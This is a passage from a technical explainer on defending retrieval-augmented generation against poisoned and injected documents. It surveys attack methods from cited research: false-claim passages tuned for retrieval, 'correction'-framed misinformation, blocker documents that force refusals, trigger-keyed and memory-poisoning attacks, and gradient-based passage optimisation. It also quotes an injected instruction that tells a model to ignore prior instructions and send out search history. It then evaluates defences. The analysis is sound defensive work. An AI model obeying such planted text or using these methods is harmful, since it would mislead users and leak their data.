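# Defending retrieval-augmented generation against poisoned and injected documents

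## How a planted document changes an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. A program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with that text in its prompt. The collection may be the open web, a company's internal wiki, a set of medical papers or an AI agent's notes from earlier tasks. Operators like RAG because they can update the collection without retraining the model. Search engines, customer-support assistants and workplace assistants all use it.

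The same arrangement gives anyone who can add a document to the collection some influence over the answers. That person needs no access to the model, the software around it or the user's conversation. Researchers call this attack corpus poisoning or knowledge poisoning, and they have studied how to carry it out more than how to stop it before retrieval. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 studies from 2020 to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 present ones that plant material before retrieval, while four of the 56 that mainly present defenses address that stage.

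### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system cuts each document into passages, a step known as chunking. A passage is the unit that the system indexes, retrieves and shows to the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built a test chatbot on the English Wikipedia of December 2018, splitting its articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The index stores these vectors alongside the passages.

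When a query arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores every passage by its similarity to the query:

score(q, p) = sim(f(q), g(p))

Here f and g are the encoders for queries and passages (sometimes the same model), and sim is a simple measure of closeness such as the dot product. This kind of retriever, called a dense retriever, returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is commonly 5 or 10. The system pastes them into a prompt with the question and standing instructions. In a typical example, Zou and colleagues told the model to answer briefly from the passages and to say "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer.

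This basic procedure doesn't test whether a passage is true. The similarity score measures only whether a passage is about the same topic as the query, so a false passage about mountains can score as high as an accurate encyclopedia entry.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages (k = 10) for the query "what is the highest mountain?", adapted from an example in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six passages give Mount Everest. One describes Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which is taller than Everest when measured from its base on the sea floor. Two are about mountaineering and do not answer the question. The last is poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted or altered it, and it gives Mount Fuji. The number of retrieved passages that the attacker controls is written k', so here k' = 1.

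Since k is fixed, a planted passage also pushes a harmless one off the list. If the attacker got three more into the top ten, Everest might still lead by six passages to four, provided the three displaced passages never mentioned Everest. If the new passages displaced three Everest passages instead, Fuji would lead by four to three.

### Being retrieved and being believed

In February 2024, Zou and colleagues published the attack that most later work takes as its starting point. They reasoned that a poisoned passage must meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top k for the target query (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its context (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but won't lead the model to the attacker's answer, and a more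 persuasive passage may rank too low to be retrieved.

PoisonedRAG gets around this by joining two pieces of text. The first resembles the question closely enough to rank highly. The second is a short, fluent statement of the false claim, written by a language model. For the mountain query, the passage would open with wording close to the question and continue with a few encyclopedic sentences stating that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain.

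Testing the two parts separately supports this reasoning. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, the retrieval part alone produced the attacker's answer for 3% of questions, the false claim alone for 69%, and the two together for 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the false claim alone succeeded every time, because the retriever ranked nearly all of those passages in the top five even without the retrieval part.

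The 97% is an attack success rate, the share of attacked queries on which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. Zou and colleagues obtained it with Google's PaLM 2, k = 5 and five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions, in a collection of 2.7 million passages. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of queries from the Bing search engine. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

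These early figures come from models that have long been superseded, and the set-up favored the attacker. Five poisoned passages competed for five places, so about 96% of what the model received on Natural Questions was poisoned, with almost nothing true to counter the false claim. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned passages among the five, and those results are more useful to a defender.

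| Poisoned passages among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first poisoned passage causes about half the damage, so a defense that removes four out of five still leaves the attacker with roughly an even chance of success. Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. With 50 passages retrieved, five of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

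The scoring slightly inflates some of the attack success rates. The test counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. It therefore counted a response that said John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When people checked GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

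### What the attacker wants

An attacker who wants something other than a false answer to a known question can plant an injected instruction, which is text that tries to command the model. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a passage that orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions and send the user's search history to an outside address. An injected instruction can also change a factual answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with planting a false claim, using a single poisoned passage and k = 5. Across four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the instruction succeeded in 67% to 85% of cases on Natural Questions, compared with 52% to 69% for a PoisonedRAG passage. This is possibly because a plain false claim has to compete with the true passages around it, while an instruction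 can tell the model to disregard them.

Injected instructions are easier to spot, however. A language model that screened the text for them caught 95% of the passages that contained instructions, but only 10% of those that stated a falsehood phrased as a correction. A product that advertises protection against prompt injection may therefore do very little about misinformation.

Some attackers only want to stop the model from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studied "blocker" documents for this purpose. A single blocker, retrieved along with legitimate passages, leads the model to decline the question by saying that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. A business owner might use one to suppress answers about bad reviews, and an employee might do the same for customer complaints. Users have little reason to suspect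 an attack, because models routinely decline questions and nobody can fact-check a refusal. Training a model to be careful may even help the attacker, since models that scored higher on existing safety measures tended to be more vulnerable to blockers.

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the query, but a trigger-activated passage works without that knowledge. In *Phantom* (2024), as Shafran and colleagues describe it, part of the poisoned document makes the retriever select it for queries that contain a chosen word or term, and the rest pushes the model towards a prepared output. A passage keyed to a brand name would not affect the mountain query, but it would affect any question that mentioned the brand. The operator cannot list the affected queries in advance, and a test on a fixed set of questions may miss the problem. Xu and colleagues count 31 of 64 attack studies that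 aim at an open-ended range of queries or records, but only two of 56 defense studies that address such attacks.

### One passage that claims to correct the others

Getting five passages into the top five is hard in practice, so research since 2025 has focused on attackers who can place only one. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two obstacles for such an attacker in *One Shot Dominance*. Models are more likely to give an answer that several passages repeat, and more likely to give one that agrees with their parametric knowledge, which is what they learned in training and can state without retrieval. Both tendencies favor Everest over the attacker's answer.

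An attacker can exploit this disadvantage by writing the poisoned passage as a correction that acknowledges other sources say Everest and explains why they are out of date. This gives the model an explanation for the disagreement, and the six honest passages look like the outdated sources described in the poisoned one.

CorruptRAG, an attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed, does this in its simplest form by calling the true answer outdated and the false one the latest finding. With one poisoned passage and k = 5, it succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases across three question sets and the same four OpenAI models. Raising k from 5 to 30 made little difference. Part of the explanation may be that few of the retrieved passages help answer the question. When Zhang and colleagues had a model judge the top five passages for 50 ordinary queries, it found fewer than three relevant to the answer for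 most queries. The attacker's single passage therefore often competes with only one or two relevant ones.

AuthChain, from Chang and colleagues, adds supporting detail in a passage that covers every element of the question in one connected chain of evidence, then attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and a recent date. Its success rate averaged 87% on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, again with one passage and k = 5. ToxicRAG, introduced by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), supplies a whole story that gives the accepted answer, describes an invented discovery that overturned it, and says that several authorities now agree on the new one. Its success rates lay between 61% and 91%.

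The ToxicRAG figures need to be read with care because the four models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters and the collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 harmless passages and 100 poisoned ones, one for each test question. Nearly half the collection was therefore poisoned, so retrieval was hardly an obstacle to the attack. Lu and colleagues also reran the older attacks in their own set-up. The template version of CorruptRAG succeeded 28% to 58% of the time, compared with 84% to 98% in the original paper. The models, collections and criteria for success all differed, so both ranges can be right, but a success rate from one set-up is not a reliable guide to another.

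Planted documents can still mislead newer models. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five single-passage attacks on eight models from four vendors. The paper's own attack, which names the true answer and explicitly denies it, did best on the small Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better on some other models. Some kinds of attack weakened faster than others from one group of models to another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that once poisoned documents had reached the model, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on GPT-5.3, 53.3% on GPT-4o, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a small test. With fifteen attempts per model, the results for GPT-5.3 and GPT-4o would differ by one attempt.

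More capable models can be easier to mislead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, split a false claim across two passages that each look harmless alone. They found that larger models were misled more often because they were better at combining the passages.

### Setting a threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker can do, and any claim that a defense works depends on the threat model it assumes. For a RAG system, the threat model has to specify who can write to the collection, how many of the top k retrieved passages an attacker could plausibly control, and what the attacker knows.

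The number of poisoned passages matters most, because beyond a certain point no method of reading the retrieved passages can help. Xiang and colleagues put that point where poisoned passages equal or outnumber the useful honest ones. If four passages give Fuji as the answer and three give Everest, a model with no reliable knowledge of its own would get it wrong, and so would a careful human reader in the same position. The limit depends on the number of useful passages, not on k, the total number retrieved, so a system that retrieves ten passages may have much less protection than that number suggests.

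It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows a good deal. Most of these experiments give the attacker the exact query, which is realistic where people work through standard questionnaires or software issues queries in fixed wording. Keeping the retriever secret does little to stop the attack. On Natural Questions with PaLM 2, PoisonedRAG had a 97% success rate whether or not the attacker had the retriever's parameters, and on HotpotQA the attacker without them did slightly better. Assumptions about the defense vary more. Zhurekbay and colleagues do not assume that their attacker knows which defense is running, while Xiang and colleagues let theirs know everything, including the defense, the model's weights and the user's query, which is a much harder test for a defense to pass.

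Who can add documents, and how many, depends on the deployment. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine determines how it ranks. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to capture all the top results of a trusted search engine, and they mostly test one poisoned passage out of ten. That assumption seems reasonable for a question about the highest mountain, which countless pages cover, but less so for one about a small company or an obscure drug, where a single new page may be most of the available material. Bad pages can also affect answers without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, once suggested putting glue on pizza, which Xiang and colleagues trace to unreliable content on indexed web pages.

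A company wiki has far fewer writers, and the company usually knows who they are, but they still include contractors, disgruntled staff and whoever wrote the third-party documents the company imports. Outsiders can also add text through customer feedback, even if they can never see the rest of the collection. The greater difficulty is that internal collections have few documents on each topic. There may be only one page on the travel policy, and an attacker with edit rights can replace the true version with a false one. A defense that counts agreeing passages can't help then, because there are no other passages to compare. The company has to rely on permissions and edit history, which sometimes fail. Xiang and colleagues cite a demonstration that poor access control left Microsoft's Copilot assistant open to hijacking.

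Agent memory is the least settled of these settings. An agent that keeps notes on past tasks retrieves them later just as a search assistant retrieves web pages, and Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant records there to change an agent's later plans and actions. These attacks can therefore do more than produce a wrong answer, and their effects can persist from one session to the next. Because the agent writes its own notes, anyone whose text it reads and summarizes may end up adding to its memory. An agent that once visited the Mount Fuji page might store the claim as a note and retrieve it months later with no sign of where it came from.

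## Checking where documents come from and weighting sources by trust

An operator can stop some of these attacks by controlling what enters the collection and recording each document's provenance, which covers who wrote it, how it arrived and whether anyone has changed it since. An attacker can choose every word of a passage but has much less control over its provenance, so provenance can help against falsehoods that read like any other text. However, a system that uses only known sources loses accurate information from unknown ones.

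### Controls at ingestion

Ingestion is the step at which the system takes in a document, before chunking and indexing. The most basic control at this step is to make every writer log in and have the server attach the writer's identity to each document. The system should give no weight to any author named in the document itself, since an attacker can type any name. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a study of filters for poisoned documents, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) assume an attacker who controls the text and every field in which a document describes itself, and their scoring ignores those fields.

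An allow-list goes further by accepting material only from named people, sites or feeds. This suits a company assistant that answers from official policies, but not a web assistant whose users want it to cover pages nobody has approved. The list also has to be narrow to give much protection. If every employee can edit the travel policy, requiring a login lets the company find out afterwards who changed it but doesn't prevent the change.

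Cryptographic hashes protect documents that are already in the collection. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single digit in the file changes the hash. If the system stores the hash of each approved version, it can detect later edits made directly in the database, unless the attacker can also rewrite the stored hashes. A version history shows who made each change and lets the operator restore the earlier text. The history should also mark which version is current, because an attacker could otherwise put back an old policy whose hash was once valid.

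Some operators may want to quarantine new documents, keeping them out of the live index until a person or program has checked them. The delay is a serious drawback for news but not for a tax manual. Quarantine also depends on the reviewer recognizing false statements, which is hard when the subject is unfamiliar.

### What a signature proves

Software distributors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a program may include code from hundreds of outside authors and nobody who installs it can read all of it. Publishers therefore sign their packages, and installers reject packages with missing or invalid signatures. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this method to the documents behind government chatbots. A publisher signs each document with a private key, and RAGShield checks the signature at ingestion and blocks any document without a valid one.

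A document, like a software update, can have a valid signature and still be harmful. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, which Patil cites, attackers slipped malicious code into the company's software updates, which the company then signed and sent to its customers. An attacker who works for a trusted publisher or takes over its account can get a false document signed in the same way.

For agent memory, Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proposes a simpler form of signing. The name stands for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval. Whenever the agent stores a memory, a trusted server computes a tag from the text, the session and the time:

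tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ID ‖ timestamp)

HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key, K. Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance of producing a valid tag, and changing any of the three inputs invalidates an existing tag. When a query arrives, the system discards every memory without a valid tag, then chooses which of the rest to show the model.

Sharma tested this on a simulated company assistant running Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten genuine policy entries in memory and 15 policy questions. Attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions when there was no defense and on none when the system checked tags. The second result is true almost by definition, since the model never saw an untagged entry. When the attacker was an ordinary user whose entries the server signed like anyone else's, attacks still succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions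 with tag checking alone.

An HMAC tag proves only that the text passed through the server holding the key during the recorded session. Linking the text to a person depends on the login for that session. A public-key signature such as RAGShield's proves that someone holding a particular private key signed the text. Neither proves that the text is true. A signature might show that a named contractor wrote the page about Mount Fuji on a certain date, even though the page is wrong about which mountain is highest.

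Signing also fails if entries can reach the collection without it. Bulk imports and administrators' scripts are likely gaps, and Sharma advises operators to make the memory store writable only through the signing server. Operators also have to change the server's key periodically in case someone steals it. Sharma suggests every 30 to 90 days, but in this design a new key invalidates every earlier memory. To keep the history, an operator would have to check each old tag and sign the entry again.

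### When the signer is the attacker

An agent that signs its own notes can sign an attacker's claim. Sharma tested this with an attacker who only talked to the agent, which then wrote the false claim into memory through its normal signed route. The claim reached the pool of retrieved memories in every trial, and without a defense the agent later repeated it to another user in 65.3% of them.

SMSR's second component tries to limit the damage from signed poison. It retrieves 20 verified memories, draws five of them at random, asks the model the question, and repeats this until it has five answers. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides. If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, a random draw of five misses it with probability

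C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 15/20 = 0.75

The attack succeeds only if the poisoned memory appears in at least three of the five draws, which happens 10.4% of the time. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% over 450 trials, and 5.3% for the attack through conversation. If the attacker had three signed memories among the 20, the worst case would rise to 68.4%. Each query also takes ten model calls instead of one. Outside an experiment, the judge can't be given the correct answer, so a working product would probably have to group the answers by meaning and count the groups.

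Patil takes a different approach to insiders by checking numbers. Checking signatures alone doesn't protect against an insider with a valid key, and comparing embeddings doesn't help much either. When a tax deduction in a passage was changed from $15,000 to $65,000, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical. RAGShield therefore extracts each amount, identifies what it refers to, and compares it with the amounts other passages give for the same item. It also keeps a calendar of official updates. US tax values normally change on January 1 after an announcement in October or November, so a new figure in April would trigger an alert.

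On 2,742 passages from five US tax authority publications, RAGShield caught all 430 figures that Patil altered, while an embedding-based check missed 82% of them. This result has limited generality because Patil altered only amounts that appeared in at least two passages, so RAGShield always had something to compare them with. In a separate test of attacks on the extraction step, 43 of 139 attempts succeeded, including every one that spelled the number out, shortened it to a form like "$15.5K" or gave it as a percentage of last year's amount. An insider with permission to edit all the publications could presumably also change every copy of a figure.

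### Trust as part of the ranking score

A signature check gives a yes or no, but many collections mix good, doubtful and unknown sources, and the operator wants to keep them all. The retriever can then prefer some sources to others. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each passage's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source:

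score(q, p) = sim(q, p) × λ(s)

Here s is the source of passage p, and the source prior λ(s) is a number between 0 and 1 for how reliable that type of source usually is. They set λ by hand for health information: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The table applies some of these values to the mountain query, using made-up similarities.

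| Passage | Similarity | Source | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Fuji is highest | 0.90 | unknown | 0.35 | 0.315 |
| Mount Everest is highest | 0.80 | blog | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| Mount Everest is highest | 0.60 | government | 0.90 | 0.540 |

The Fuji passage has the highest similarity, but the source prior moves it to last place. Because its source is unknown, the page would score only 0.35 even with a perfect similarity of 1, so any government page with a similarity above 0.39 would outrank it. But if the attacker got the page labeled as peer-reviewed, it would score 0.855 and easily rank first.

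Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the method on a 120-document health collection with ten queries. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. To test poisoning, they used ten misleading documents, all labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. Their average share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. Results worsened for two queries, and after reranking, all ten queries still had at least one misleading document in the top five. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, a single poisoned passage among five gave the attacker about an even chance of success, so a drop from an average of 1.6 such passages to 1.4 would probably not protect users much. The study measured retrieval, not a model's answers.

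### How a system decides whom to trust

A fixed list like the one above is easy to inspect and needs no data to set up. On the web, a search engine's ranking can serve as a rough substitute. But a list made by hand records reputation, which may be out of date or of little use for a particular subject, and someone has to place every new source on it.

Another method infers reliability from agreement between sources. In 2014 a Google team described Knowledge Vault, which extracted statements from web pages and estimated how likely each was to be true. The estimate depended on how many pages and extraction programs supported the statement and how well it fitted existing databases. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents reliability-aware RAG (RA-RAG), which uses agreement to score the sources themselves. It adapts a method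 for combining labels from crowdsourced workers.

RA-RAG first writes a set of test questions based on the documents and answers each question separately from each of the N sources. At the start every source has the same weight. The system takes the answer with the most weight behind it as correct for the time being, then calculates how often each source agreed with these answers, ignoring questions on which the source had nothing to say. If that share is ŵ, the source's new weight is

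v = N × ŵ − 1

The system chooses the answers again with the new weights and repeats the process until the weights settle. To answer a real query, it checks sources from most to least reliable until it has found enough with relevant material, then takes a weighted vote of their answers.

With five sources, one that agreed 90% of the time has a weight of 3.5, and one that agreed 30% of the time has a weight of 0.5. If one source with a weight of 3.5 gives the answer Everest and three with weights of 0.5 give Fuji, Everest wins by 3.5 to 1.5. A source that agreed less than 20% of the time gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

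Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG consistently outperformed the baselines, including an unweighted vote, on collections they built from sources of differing reliability. In the harshest version, each source was accurate either 90% or 10% of the time, which makes the unreliable ones fairly easy to identify. A more careful attacker would publish accurate material on every subject but one, gain a high weight, and use it to promote a false answer on the remaining subject.

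The procedure also works only if the honest sources win the first round. Suppose one attacker controls three of the five sources, which all give the same false answer to every test question, while the other two give the true one. The false answers win by three votes to two, so the attacker's sources agree with the winning answer 100% of the time. Their weights go to 4, the honest sources' weights drop to −1, and further rounds can't undo this. The same thing can happen without an attacker if several sites copy one mistake.

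Human review gives evidence that doesn't depend on other sources. The usual way to turn reviews into a trust score is a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. If reviewers have found g of a source's documents good and h harmful, the estimated reliability is

trust = (α + g) / (α + β + g + h)

where α and β express what the operator assumed beforehand. With both set to 1, a new source starts at 0.5, and nine good reviews and one bad one take it to 10/12, or 0.83. A cautious operator could set β to 3, so that new sources start at 0.25. Kumar and Sahaym use a Beta estimate for each source to adjust the score that their filter gives a document. They found no earlier defense in their survey that kept a trust score for each source and had a defined way to update it from feedback.

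All these methods put new honest sources at a disadvantage because they have no record, and ranking can keep them from ever getting one. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested weights that changed after each query, using known correct labels as feedback. After ten queries, the weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. The weights for blogs, user-generated text and unknown sources did not change, because none of their documents had reached the top five. Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked documents would give these sources a chance to earn higher weights, but it would take up reviewers' time.

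A trust score falls slowly when an attacker takes over a source with a long good record. In the Beta formula with α and β set to 1, a source with 98 good reviews and no bad ones has a score of 0.99. If an attacker takes it over and reviewers then find ten harmful documents in a row, the score is still 0.90. Giving recent reviews more weight makes the score fall faster, but an operator who knows that someone has broken into an account should suspend it without waiting for the score to fall.

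Attackers can also target the trust system. Kumar and Sahaym consider attackers who try to lower trust in honest sources and others who corrupt some of the review records. They studied false reviews only in simulation, and all their results for the full system assume the reviews are accurate.

In a Sybil attack, an attacker opens many accounts, each of which gets a newcomer's trust and can vouch for the others. Kumar and Sahaym leave prevention to whoever issues the accounts. Limits on each account don't help unless accounts are hard to obtain. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write, but three accounts that add one memory each can raise SMSR's worst case from 10.4% to 68.4%. Counting organizations or verified people is safer than counting accounts, though few public collections can do that.

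### How much weight trust should carry

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how different weights affect an agent's memory, using Karunanidhi's open-source memory system, Aegis. The test drew 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides each answer in a long chat history, here about 250 exchanges. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary conversational language. These 360 poisoned memories made up about 1.2% of the total. The attacker did not try to refine them. Aegis also screens new memories for suspicious content, but it rejected none of the 360.

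Aegis ranks memories by a sum that includes similarity and trust:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

Trust is 0 for memories from untrusted channels such as web pages and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The poisoned memories carried the untrusted label, and the genuine ones carried the internal label. For each question, the system retrieved 15 memories and passed them to Claude Sonnet 5.

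| Set-up | w_s | w_t | Correct answers | Poison among retrieved memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 85.0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust ignored | – | 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Attack, default weights | 0.60 | 0.15 | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Attack, higher trust weight | 0.45 | 0.35 | 47.5% | 8.8% |

The default weights made no detectable difference because the penalty for the poisoned memory's label was too small. A poisoned memory outranks a genuine one when its advantage in similarity exceeds this penalty, which is w_t × 0.7 / w_s. The default weights give a penalty of 0.175, but the poison was phrased to match the questions and had an advantage of 0.32. The higher trust weight raises the penalty to 0.544, and the poisoned memory then ranked first for only 2% of questions, compared with 100% when the system ignored trust.

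The higher weight also seriously reduced accuracy when correct information was labeled untrusted. Karunanidhi built another version of the memory with no poison, in which the exchanges containing the true answers carried the untrusted label. When the system ignored trust, it answered 85.8% of questions correctly. With w_t at 0.35, it answered only 4.2% correctly, because it never retrieved a memory containing the evidence. In nearly all cases, the model did at least respond that it didn't know. An agent that stores useful information from web pages or tools would fail to retrieve it in the same way.

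Under the higher weight, poison still made up 8.8% of the retrieved memories in the table, although Karunanidhi concludes that this weight excludes untrusted material altogether. The figures suggest a worse result than total exclusion, because text written to match the question could sometimes overcome the penalty, while honest text from an untrusted channel could not.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested the idea. A cap would leave room for honest material from those sources, though it would have to be tight to limit poisoning. The poison in this experiment filled three of the 15 places, so a 20% cap would have changed nothing. The attacker's text would also usually outrank honest text for the places left to untrusted sources.

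This experiment depends on the labels staying attached to the right memories. Karunanidhi discusses Yedidel Louck's argument that attackers can launder a source, for instance through the notes an agent writes about pages it has read. The stored Fuji claim would then carry the agent's trust level. To prevent this, a note has to keep the origin of whatever the agent read when writing it.

### Labels that give away the poison

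Many tests of source weighting make the defense look better than it is, because the researchers give the poisoned documents a label that no harmless document has. A system can then remove the poisoned documents by penalizing that label, without detecting the poisoning itself.

The clearest case is a three-stage defense by Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*. Its second stage scores each retrieved document by

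trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

and drops documents below 0.35. Consistency measures how many words a document shares with the others retrieved. Provenance is 1.0 for approved sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for sources tagged "POISONED", a tag that the researchers had put on the documents they planted. Take a planted document with a consistency of 0.4 and a relevance of 0.8. With the tag it scores 0.345, and the system drops it. Under an ordinary unknown label it would score 0.525 and stay.

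Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that the tag assumes the operator can already identify the attacker's documents on arrival, which is "the problem the defense exists to solve". They also correct an earlier version of their paper, which said that the tag was not contributing to the result. The whole system also failed against an attacker who adapted to it. The formula has another weakness that doesn't depend on the tag. It gives an approved source a score of at least 0.45 whatever its document contains, so this stage can never drop poison from a compromised approved source.

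Other studies share the flaw to some degree. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave all their misleading documents low-trust labels and say some success was therefore to be expected. When they gave such documents better labels, the reranker suppressed them less effectively. Kumar and Sahaym report a "provenance leakage" of 1.000 for their data, and they do not count their trust scores as evidence of detection. The leakage figure appears to mean that the poisoned documents could be identified by source alone.

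To test whether the method helped only when the untrusted label coincided with the poison, Karunanidhi marked about a fifth of the harmless exchanges as untrusted. About 94% of the untrusted material was then harmless, but the higher trust weight still raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, so the method could help without the label coinciding with the poison. However, the exchanges that contained the answers all kept their trusted label, and the penalty removed distracting material along with the poison, which made the questions easier.

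None of these versions of the memory put the evidence and the poison in the same untrusted channel. An agent that looks things up on the web ordinarily gets both from the same channel. They would then have the same trust score, so similarity would decide between them, and in this experiment the poison had the advantage on similarity.

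## Making the retriever harder to fool

When legitimate and poisoned passages come from equally trusted sources, their similarity to the query determines which of them reach the model. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can systematically raise a poisoned passage's similarity. A dense retriever is a neural network whose score is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in the input would raise or lower the score. The attacker can use these directions, called gradients, to adjust the passage, just as developers use them to adjust the network during training.

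### Optimizing a passage word by word

HotFlip is a method for fooling language models by swapping words, and in 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues turned it against document collections. Their attacker has the retriever and a set of typical queries. The attacker sorts the queries into groups of similar ones and writes one passage a for each group Q, aiming for the highest average similarity:

maximize (1/|Q|) × Σ sim(q, a), summed over the queries q in Q

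The program starts with 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a random passage. It picks one position and uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the average if placed there. The estimate is rough, so the program tries the 100 most promising tokens and keeps the best one if it actually raises the average. It repeats this up to 5,000 times.

The result is a string of unrelated words that lies close to many queries. In the original experiments with Contriever as the retriever, one such passage among 2.7 million reached the top 20 for 84% of new Natural Questions queries, and fifty passages raised this to 99%. These percentages measure only retrieval. The gibberish contains no false claim, so an attacker would have to add one.

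Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these findings. When they reran the original code, one passage had an 80% success rate against Contriever. Against a version of Contriever trained further on MS-MARCO, they measured 48%. The original paper reported 0.5%, which they suspect is a typo. Other retrievers were much more resistant. With a version of the older retriever DPR trained on Natural Questions, ten passages reached the top 20 for only about 1% of queries.

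The reproduction also made the attack faster, cutting the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. With a dot product, a passage's average score across a batch of queries equals its score against the average query, so the program can work with one vector instead of the whole batch. The attacker doesn't need queries, because the attack can target the average of the collection's own passages instead. When the team did this, poison amounting to 0.01% of the collection reached the top 20 for over 80% of queries with both versions of Contriever. The collections they tested had 8,674 and 57,638 documents, so 0.01% was about one passage and six passages, respectively.

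Passages optimized with HotFlip against one retriever almost never worked on another. Across seven retrievers, most of the transfer rates were 0.0%. Keeping the retriever secret therefore helps against HotFlip, but it did little against PoisonedRAG, which places text resembling the question in the passage. An operator who uses a publicly available retriever has this protection only if the attacker can't find out which one it is.

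### Similarity measures and vector length

Part of Contriever's weakness comes from the dot product, which depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them:

f(q) · g(p) = |f(q)| × |g(p)| × cos θ

An attacker can therefore raise a passage's score by lengthening its vector, without bringing its direction any closer to the query's. In the attack on the smaller collection, Li and colleagues found that poisoned passages had an average vector length of 8.51 in Contriever, compared with 1.69 for normal ones. At those lengths, a poisoned passage with a cosine of 0.2 scores slightly higher than a normal passage pointing in exactly the query's direction. In Dragon+, a retriever that resisted the attack much better, the averages were 70.87 for poisoned passages and 65.65 for normal ones.

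Cosine similarity divides out the vectors' lengths, so a passage gains no advantage from having a long vector. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found dot-product retrieval more vulnerable than cosine, although every retriever they tested was susceptible. Switching to cosine may reduce accuracy somewhat if the developers trained the model for dot products, which tend to work better for long passages. An operator who keeps the dot product could at least flag new passages with unusually long vectors.

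### Retrievers built on large language models

Contriever has 110 million parameters, but many newer retrievers are built on language models with several billion. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports an optimized HotFlip attack on six of these larger retrievers and two smaller ones. The attacker had full access to each model and added 50 passages of 50 tokens each to collections of millions. The table shows the share of new queries for which at least one of the added passages reached the top 20.

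| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
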